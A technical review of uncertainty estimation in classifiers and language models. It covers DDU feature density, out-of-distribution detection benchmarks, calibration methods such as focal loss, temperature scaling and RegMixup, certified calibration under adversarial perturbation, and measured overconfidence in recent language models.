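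Density also changed with more training data, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should. As the training set grew from 10% to 100% of CIFAR-10, the average log density of test images rose from −1,715 to −325. Softmax entropy showed no steady trend and stayed between 0.23 and 0.32.

For OoD detection, the researchers trained Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them on house numbers from SVHN and photographs from two other datasets. The table gives the average AUROC over 25 runs, in percent.

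| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.44 | 89.39 | 88.42 |
| DUQ | 93.71 | 85.92 | 86.83 |
| SNGP | 94.00 | 91.13 | 89.97 |
| DDU | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 |
| Five-network ensemble, total entropy | 97.73 | 92.13 | 90.06 |

DDU matches the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar inputs with about a fifth of the computation, although the ensemble classifies more accurately (96.59% against 95.97%). DDU's advantage over softmax entropy depends on the network. On house numbers, it was 3.4 points with the Wide-ResNet but only 1.0 with a ResNet-50. The focal-loss experiments also showed that a Wide-ResNet easily detects house numbers as unfamiliar.

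ImageNet-O is much harder. It contains photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes, chosen because a classifier was confident about them. With a ResNet-50, softmax entropy gave an AUROC of 50.65%, the mutual information of a three-network ensemble gave 55.46%, and DDU gave 59.44%. DDU was the best of the methods compared, but its score is still too close to the 50% expected from guessing to be of much practical use.

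### How much spectral normalisation adds

Mukhoti and colleagues also fitted the Gaussians to networks trained without spectral normalisation. For a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, replacing softmax entropy with density raised the AUROC on house numbers from 94.44% to 96.08%, and adding spectral normalisation raised it to 97.86%. On the other two image sets, normalisation added less than half a point. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, normalisation made no difference on house numbers (87.54% without it, 87.53% with it) but added five points on Tiny-ImageNet.

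The choice of network mattered more. With VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, density reached only 89.3% on house numbers, and adding spectral normalisation raised it to 89.6%. With VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, density did slightly worse than softmax entropy. The researchers conclude that residual connections probably account for most of the method's success, which is plausible, though VGG-16 and a Wide-ResNet differ in other ways too. For someone who already has a trained residual network, the easiest experiment is to fit the Gaussians to it without retraining it.

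### Independent tests

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested DDU and other single-pass methods in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. They trained ResNet-50s on the CIFAR datasets and added 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. They also extended DDU to semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene, by fitting the Gaussians to the features at each location in the image. The street scenes came from Cityscapes, with artificial corruptions added, and from the driving simulator CARLA, with midday scenes for training and scenes with rain and fading light for testing.

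They use "calibration" to mean the AUROC for ranking wrong predictions above right ones by uncertainty (shown here in percent), rather than ECE.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 78.2 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 85.4 |
| DDU density | 67.3 | 63.5 | 73.1 | 46.7 |
| SNGP | 83.3 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 85.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 85.0 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 86.3 |

On CARLA, density was worse than guessing. Postels and colleagues suggest that features carry much information unrelated to whether a prediction is correct. A car that looks unusual may still be easy to recognize, and a patch of pixels may be ambiguous even though it looks common.

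This is consistent with the Oxford results, because the task was different. Mukhoti and colleagues also used corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but they tested whether density could distinguish them from clean ones, and DDU did this better than softmax entropy. Postels and colleagues used density alone to find mistakes, whereas DDU checks density and then softmax entropy, which would catch some of the ambiguous cases. Even so, the test by Postels and colleagues rules out density as a general-purpose warning of error.

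The results in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) are less favourable to DDU. The paper compared 18 methods for detecting unusual images on ImageNet, starting from pretrained ResNet-50s. The task was to distinguish clean photographs from mildly corrupted ones, on which accuracy fell by 27%. DDU came last, with an AUROC of 67.5%. The Mahalanobis method, an older relative of DDU that also fits Gaussians to features, came first, but it had an unfair advantage because it trained on examples of the same corruptions.

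Mucsányi and colleagues conclude more broadly that no existing method separates the two uncertainties in practice. Their main evidence is that aleatoric and epistemic scores had rank correlations of at least 0.78 on ImageNet. However, they calculated these correlations for ensembles and other methods that split one total uncertainty into two parts, which DDU does not do. They also paired the Mahalanobis score with the softmax entropy of an ordinary network, which resembles DDU's design, and found a correlation of only 0.15. They suggest this approach for future work.

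A high correlation between uncertainty scores may not be a failure. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, used CIFAR-10 test images, each labelled by about fifty people, to estimate how ambiguous each image is and how much avoidable error a model makes on it. These two quantities had a correlation of 0.87, because the models mostly failed on ambiguous images. Accurate scores for ambiguity and avoidable error would therefore be correlated too.

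Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 methods, including DDU, on several tasks. A method's rank in OoD detection barely predicted its rank in finding avoidable error. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images resembled the training data and 0.04 when they did not.

DDU's worst results are on brain signals. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise three kinds of real or imagined movement (or rest) from electrodes on the scalp, then tested whether they could detect a fourth. DDU's median AUROC on three datasets was 51.9%, 50.4% and 48.9%, compared with 54.7%, 54.5% and 66.5% for plain softmax. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random neurons switched off, did best overall, with 59.7%, 73.7% and 67.9%. This was only a partial test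 of DDU, because the researchers applied spectral normalisation to a single layer of a compact network designed for brain signals.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) are more favourable. In their survey of published work, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, they rate DDU and DUQ as top-tier for OoD detection that takes little compute. They ran no new experiments, and the results on ImageNet and brain signals suggest that their rating is too general.

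### Why the results differ

The disagreement arises partly because the tests use different definitions of unfamiliar. House numbers are OoD for a CIFAR-10 network, whereas mildly corrupted ImageNet photographs are only a distribution shift. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best possible OoD score is an input's density among unfamiliar inputs divided by its density among familiar ones. DDU estimates only the density among familiar inputs. In the one-dimensional example, it would easily detect unfamiliar inputs near 8 but miss any near 2. No detector that learns only from familiar data can be best for every kind of unfamiliar input.

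The size of the task probably matters too. Mucsányi and colleagues repeated their experiments on CIFAR-10 and found that methods ranked very differently than on ImageNet in nine of thirteen tasks. DDU has particular difficulty with large tasks because it needs a separate covariance matrix for each class. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image, but ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class, too few to determine a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix. The Mahalanobis method avoids this problem by using one matrix for all classes. A shortage of data may also have hurt DDU on brain signals, where two of the three datasets had only about 100 training examples per class. However, DDU did no better on the third, which had over 300.

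Starting from a pretrained network is another possible cause. The networks in the CIFAR experiments were trained with spectral normalisation from the start. Mucsányi and colleagues added it to pretrained networks, where it may not restore distinctions they had already discarded.

### What to check before relying on density

The most useful check is to collect a few hundred unfamiliar inputs of the kinds likely to occur in use, and compare the AUROC of density with that of softmax entropy from the same network. If density's AUROC is not clearly higher, there is no reason to add it. The collection should include both inputs that resemble the training data and inputs that do not. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) do this in *probly*, a software package for measuring uncertainty, where they test ImageNet models separately on near and far OoD images.

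The threshold needs a separate check on familiar data held out from training, because the Gaussians fit the training features more closely than they fit new ones. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the threshold flags 1% of familiar inputs, at least 90% of flagged inputs are familiar.

Softmax confidence or entropy is the better choice when the main goal is to catch wrong answers, with density added only as a separate check to flag inputs the classifier should not handle at all. If there is enough compute for several networks, a deep ensemble is safer. It was much better than density at finding mistakes under distribution shift, matched it on most of the Oxford group's own OoD tests, and usually improves accuracy as well.

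## Testing confidence under the conditions of use

A confidence score matters when it changes a decision, such as whether to act on a classifier's answer or refer the case to a person. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 10 and a referral has a loss of 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, acting on it has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − p). That is less than the loss from a referral only when p is above 0.9, so the system should refer every case with confidence below 0.9.

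Overconfidence makes this rule fail. If a classifier assigns 0.95 confidence to a group of cases but is right on only 80% of them, the system accepts them all. The expected cost is 0.5 per case, but the actual cost averages 2, twice the cost of referral.

Calibration prevents this loss, but it doesn't make the scores useful. Suppose two classifiers are both right 80% of the time. The first gives every input a confidence of 0.8, so the system refers every case, at a loss of 1 per case. The second gives half its inputs a confidence of 0.98 and the other half 0.62, and its accuracy on each half matches its confidence. The system accepts the high-confidence half, at an average loss of 0.2, and refers the rest, which brings the overall average to 0.6 per case. Both classifiers are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but the second's confidence is better at ranking right answers above wrong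 ones. Its AUROC is about 78%, compared with 50% for the first.

If the penalties never change, an engineer can skip calibration and choose the threshold with the lowest total penalty on held-out cases. Calibration is more valuable when penalties vary. If the penalty for an error rises from 10 to 100, the threshold rises to 0.99, and an engineer with calibrated scores can make that change without searching held-out cases again.

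### Calibration and catching errors

In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tested whether calibration methods help users catch errors. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times for each method, and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They found most of the methods useless or harmful for this purpose.

Label smoothing lowered the AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones the most, from 90.8% to 81.9% with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. Focal loss had a much smaller effect. On the same network, it cut the ECE from 4.14% to 1.60%, while its AUROC was 90.70%, compared with 90.76% for cross-entropy. Focal loss had a lower AUROC than cross-entropy in all eight pairings of a CIFAR dataset and a network, by between 0.06 and 1.4 points. On ImageNet, the AUROC fell from 85.9% to 84.8%.

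Zhu and colleagues give much the same explanation as Wang and colleagues. These training methods limit confidence even on inputs the network classifies correctly, so confidence levels for right and wrong answers overlap more.

Temperature scaling does not help to catch errors either. With two classes, it cannot help because dividing all logits by the same number does not change how the inputs rank by confidence. With more classes, the ranking can change slightly, but the improvement was negligible even when the researchers chose the temperature that caught errors best on the test set itself.

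Someone whose main aim is to catch errors has no reason to choose focal loss, but calling it harmful would overstate the problem. A system with a fixed threshold of 0.9 could easily gain more from the lower ECE than it loses from a one-point drop in AUROC.

Zhu and colleagues got better results by looking for flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes barely affect the loss. They combined two existing techniques. One averages the weights from several points in training, and the other trains the network to perform well even when its weights shift slightly in the worst direction. With the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the combination improved both error detection and calibration, raising the AUROC to 93.8% and lowering the ECE to 0.50%. On corrupted images, it raised the AUROC from 79.5% to 84.7%.

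Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, found that many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs also make errors harder to catch, because they lower confidence in correct answers to familiar inputs. In independent tests, DDU's feature density was likewise a poor guide to errors.

### A separate temperature for each input

The Torr Vision Group tried to fix the main weakness of temperature scaling by predicting a different temperature for each input. Ideally, wrong answers would get a high temperature and right answers a low one. A temperature of 0.5, for example, raises the confidence for logits of 4, 2 and 0 from 0.87 to 0.98. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, developed a method that works on an already trained classifier:

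1. Take the classifier's features for held-out images, and train a small network (a variational autoencoder) to compress them so that each class forms its own Gaussian cluster.
2. For each image, compute how likely its compressed features are under each class's Gaussian.
3. Feed these likelihoods to a second small network, which outputs the temperature.

Both networks train together, in under a minute for most datasets. The loss rewards a low temperature when the classifier is right and a high one when it is wrong. The images must be held out because a classifier gets nearly all its training images right, so the temperature network would learn to give every image a low temperature. Like ordinary temperature scaling, this method doesn't change the predicted class.

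The method improved calibration on ordinary test images. With a Wide-ResNet, it reduced the ECE from 0.93% with a single temperature to 0.76% on CIFAR-10, and from 3.76% to 2.95% on CIFAR-100. With a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, it reduced the ECE from 7.64% to 4.51%.

Calibration was much worse under distribution shift. A single temperature gave the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 an ECE of 1.41% on clean images but 12.72% on corrupted ones. Separate temperatures reduced the ECE on corrupted images only to 10.86%, and with the Wide-ResNet they made almost no difference (12.03% against 12.19%). With either method, a confidence threshold that works on clean images will therefore let through far too many errors on corrupted ones.

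Joy and colleagues also measured how the accuracy of the remaining predictions changes as a system rejects more of its least confident ones. For the ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, their summary score was 79.8% without scaling, 79.6% with one temperature and 81.3% with separate temperatures. On CIFAR-100, separate temperatures gained less than 0.1 points over no scaling. On a set of newly collected, harder photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes, the method gave higher temperatures to right and wrong answers alike, so the temperatures reflected the difficulty of the photographs but did not separate the classifier's errors from its correct answers.

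### Training on blended images

Puneet Dokania, who worked on both focal loss and separate temperatures, said in a tutorial that calibration is "not necessarily" enough for reliable uncertainty. In *Calibration of Deep Neural Networks and Beyond…* (Dokania, 2023), the aim is a model that is accurate and calibrated on familiar data and becomes less certain as inputs differ more from that data. The group's method for this is *RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022).

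It builds on Mixup, a technique that trains a network on blends of two images. A pixel-by-pixel blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". Plain Mixup trains only on blends, usually with one image dominating. Because no training image has a definite label, the network learns to spread its probabilities across classes on every input, and its uncertainty no longer distinguishes unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

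RegMixup trains on both clean and blended images:

loss = cross-entropy on the clean image + η × cross-entropy on the blend

Setting η to 1 works well. Because the clean images keep the network accurate, the blends can be much stronger, close to half and half. These blends look unlike anything in the training data, so the network learns to be confident about clean images and uncertain about strange ones.

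The table shows results, in percent, for a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10 images.

| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | House numbers | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 96.14 | 76.60 | 96.00 | 86.44 |
| Mixup | 97.01 | 81.68 | 87.53 | 84.02 |
| RegMixup | 97.46 | 83.13 | 96.72 | 90.19 |
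| Five-network ensemble | 96.75 | 78.32 | 97.53 | 89.52 |

RegMixup was more accurate than the ensemble and about as good at detecting unfamiliar images. Training takes about 1.5 times as long as with cross-entropy, far less than for the ensemble, and prediction requires no extra computation.

Another technique, AugMix, did much better on the corrupted images, with 90.0% accuracy. But on CIFAR-10.2, a set of newly collected photographs of the same classes, it reached only 85.9%, while RegMixup reached 88.1%. Pinto and colleagues suspect that the distortions AugMix uses in training resemble the artificial corruptions in the test. Anyone choosing between such methods should therefore test them on real changes in the data, such as images from a new camera or hospital.

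The benefits were smaller on ImageNet. RegMixup raised accuracy from 76.6% to 77.7%, but it raised the AUROC only from 56.0% to 57.1% on ImageNet-O, the hard set of unfamiliar photographs on which DDU also struggled. A system that relied on RegMixup's scores to detect these photographs would still miss many of them.

### Limits on what an attacker can do

An attacker can deliberately distort a classifier's confidence by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. If the predicted class stays the same, so does the accuracy, and someone who monitors only accuracy will miss the attack. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) calculate how bad calibration could become under any change up to a given size.

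The method starts from a classifier that combines its predictions on many noisy copies of each image. For such a classifier, existing theorems guarantee that no change to the image within a certain radius can alter the predicted class, and they also give lower and upper limits for the confidence. The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

These limits give an upper bound on the Brier score, here the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one). The score is worst when every right answer has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong answer has its highest. For example, the squared gap is at most (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 for a right answer whose confidence can vary from 0.7 to 0.9, and at most 0.8² = 0.64 for a wrong answer whose confidence can vary from 0.5 to 0.8.

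ECE has no such formula, because a change in confidence can move a prediction into another bin. Emde and colleagues therefore search for the worst combination numerically. The search can miss the true worst case, so the result is an estimate, not a strict guarantee. They also trained networks to keep calibration stable. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 in percent. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier provably gets right within the radius.

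| Radius | Certified accuracy | Worst-case ECE, standard robust training | Worst-case ECE, best new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86 | 10.90 | 9.97 |
| 0.20 | 74–78 | 27.83 | 27.07 |
| 0.50 | 56–59 | 49.30 | 41.32 |
| 1.00 | 35–38 | 56.36 | 47.08 |

The new training helps at the larger radii, but a possible gap of 41 points between confidence and accuracy makes a referral threshold of 0.9 meaningless. A real attack may do less harm than the worst case, but the figures cover only predictions whose class the theorems guarantee. On ImageNet, the training improved results by only 1–2%. The researchers used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and that much computation suits an audit better than a live system.

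### Language models as classifiers

The group's results on images are not evidence about language models or the agents built on them. Dokania called language models an open problem in 2023. But some of the same tools apply to language models. A model that answers a multiple-choice question by picking A, B, C or D is a four-class classifier, so engineers can measure its ECE and AUROC in the usual way.

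Tao, Dong and colleagues, including Torr, tested the confidence of 80 language models in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025). Using MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, they compared three kinds of confidence: the probability of the words in the response, a number stated by the model, and hedges such as "probably", which a second language model scored. Hedging gave the best average calibration (ECE) and error detection (AUROC), though the researchers had checked the scoring model only on a small scale. For hedging, a model's ECE and AUROC were almost unrelated, so language models also need a separate test for each.

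The choice of training loss also affects calibration in language models. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a small, older model, on multiple-choice science questions. The model's ECE was lowest early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. Mukhoti and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in image networks. On the ARC-Challenge questions, focal loss reduced the final ECE from 17.2% to 13.0%, while accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.9%.

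The researchers' own method did much better, with an ECE of 3.6%. It saves a copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and penalizes the final model for departing from that copy's probabilities and from the class structure of its features. When they fine-tuned on easier science questions and tested on common-sense ones, the ECE was 25.4% with cross-entropy, 19.5% with focal loss and 12.5% with their method. Focal loss therefore helps with this kind of fine-tuning but is no longer the best choice, and models are still seriously overconfident on a new type of question. The main comparison leaves out temperature scaling, so it doesn't show whether that simpler correction would have been enough.

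The effect of other kinds of training is less clear. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites research in which reward-based training made models overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning tended to keep them calibrated. But Llama3-8B became overconfident under supervised fine-tuning, and Tao and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models were better calibrated after post-training than before.

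### How overconfident current models are

Most users of language models see only the text, so they can act only on the confidence the model states. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time.

The error in the models' confidence depended on how hard the question was. In one test, the models predicted how long a person of a given age and sex would live and estimated the chance that the prediction was close. They gave a 34% chance of being within one year of the correct answer, when the true chance was 10%, and an 81% chance of being within 20 years, when the true chance was 92%. A single correction fitted on questions of mixed difficulty would leave the models overconfident on the hard ones, where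 referral matters most.

Several studies from late 2026 tested newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covers question answering, and *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) covers identifying who wrote a text. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The table compares average stated confidence with accuracy, in percent.

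| Model | Task | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | answering questions | 98.5 | 82.9 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | resolving open conjectures | 61.7 | 10.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | naming an author | 13.9 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | naming an author | 22.3 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | naming an author | 43 | 5 |

The first row covers answers with a stated confidence of at least 90, which were almost all of the model's answers. Under the costs in the referral example, a system would accept all of them. The expected cost per answer would be 0.15, but the actual cost would be 1.71, which is higher than the cost of referring each one.

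The gap on the conjectures is partly a result of the design. The model chose problems that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving, which favours problems whose chances it overestimates. The figure probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence about conjectures in general, but it is relevant to anyone who lets a model decide which problems to work on.

Some models are underconfident or close to calibrated. Anthropic's Claude models understated their confidence when naming authors, and only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers were wrong at a stated confidence of 80% or more, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. An earlier version, Fable 5, was close to calibrated in the question-answering test but became mildly overconfident when the researchers buried the evidence among other material. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same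 generation, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

A model's stated confidence may also fail to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. When six leading models tried to identify which answer a seventeen-year-old had written, the confidence scores from five of them were not useful for telling whether the model was right. An engineer therefore has to test each model on the task it will perform.

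### Free-form answers

The group's methods for classifiers rely on a fixed list of classes, which an open question does not have. A language model can phrase one answer as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris". The answer's probability is divided among all its wordings, so each wording can have a low probability even when the answer's total probability is high.

Tao and colleagues used a word-based confidence score, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens (words or word pieces) in a response. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the response has a probability of 0.08 and a score of 0.43. The score is the same whether the unlikely token is a wrong date or just an unusual adjective. Written reasoning adds another problem. Michael and colleagues point out that once a model has written "the answer should be C", the letter C becomes very probable whether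 or not it is correct.

One alternative is to sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing and measure how much the groups disagree. Deep ensembles use disagreement in a similar way. But sampling multiplies the computation required, and a model that repeats the same mistake every time will still look certain.

The group now also studies agents, which raise a further difficulty because they take many steps. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 36%. Even perfect calibration at every step would not be enough for a user to decide when to stop the agent and call a person, because that also depends on how errors accumulate and whether the agent can undo them.
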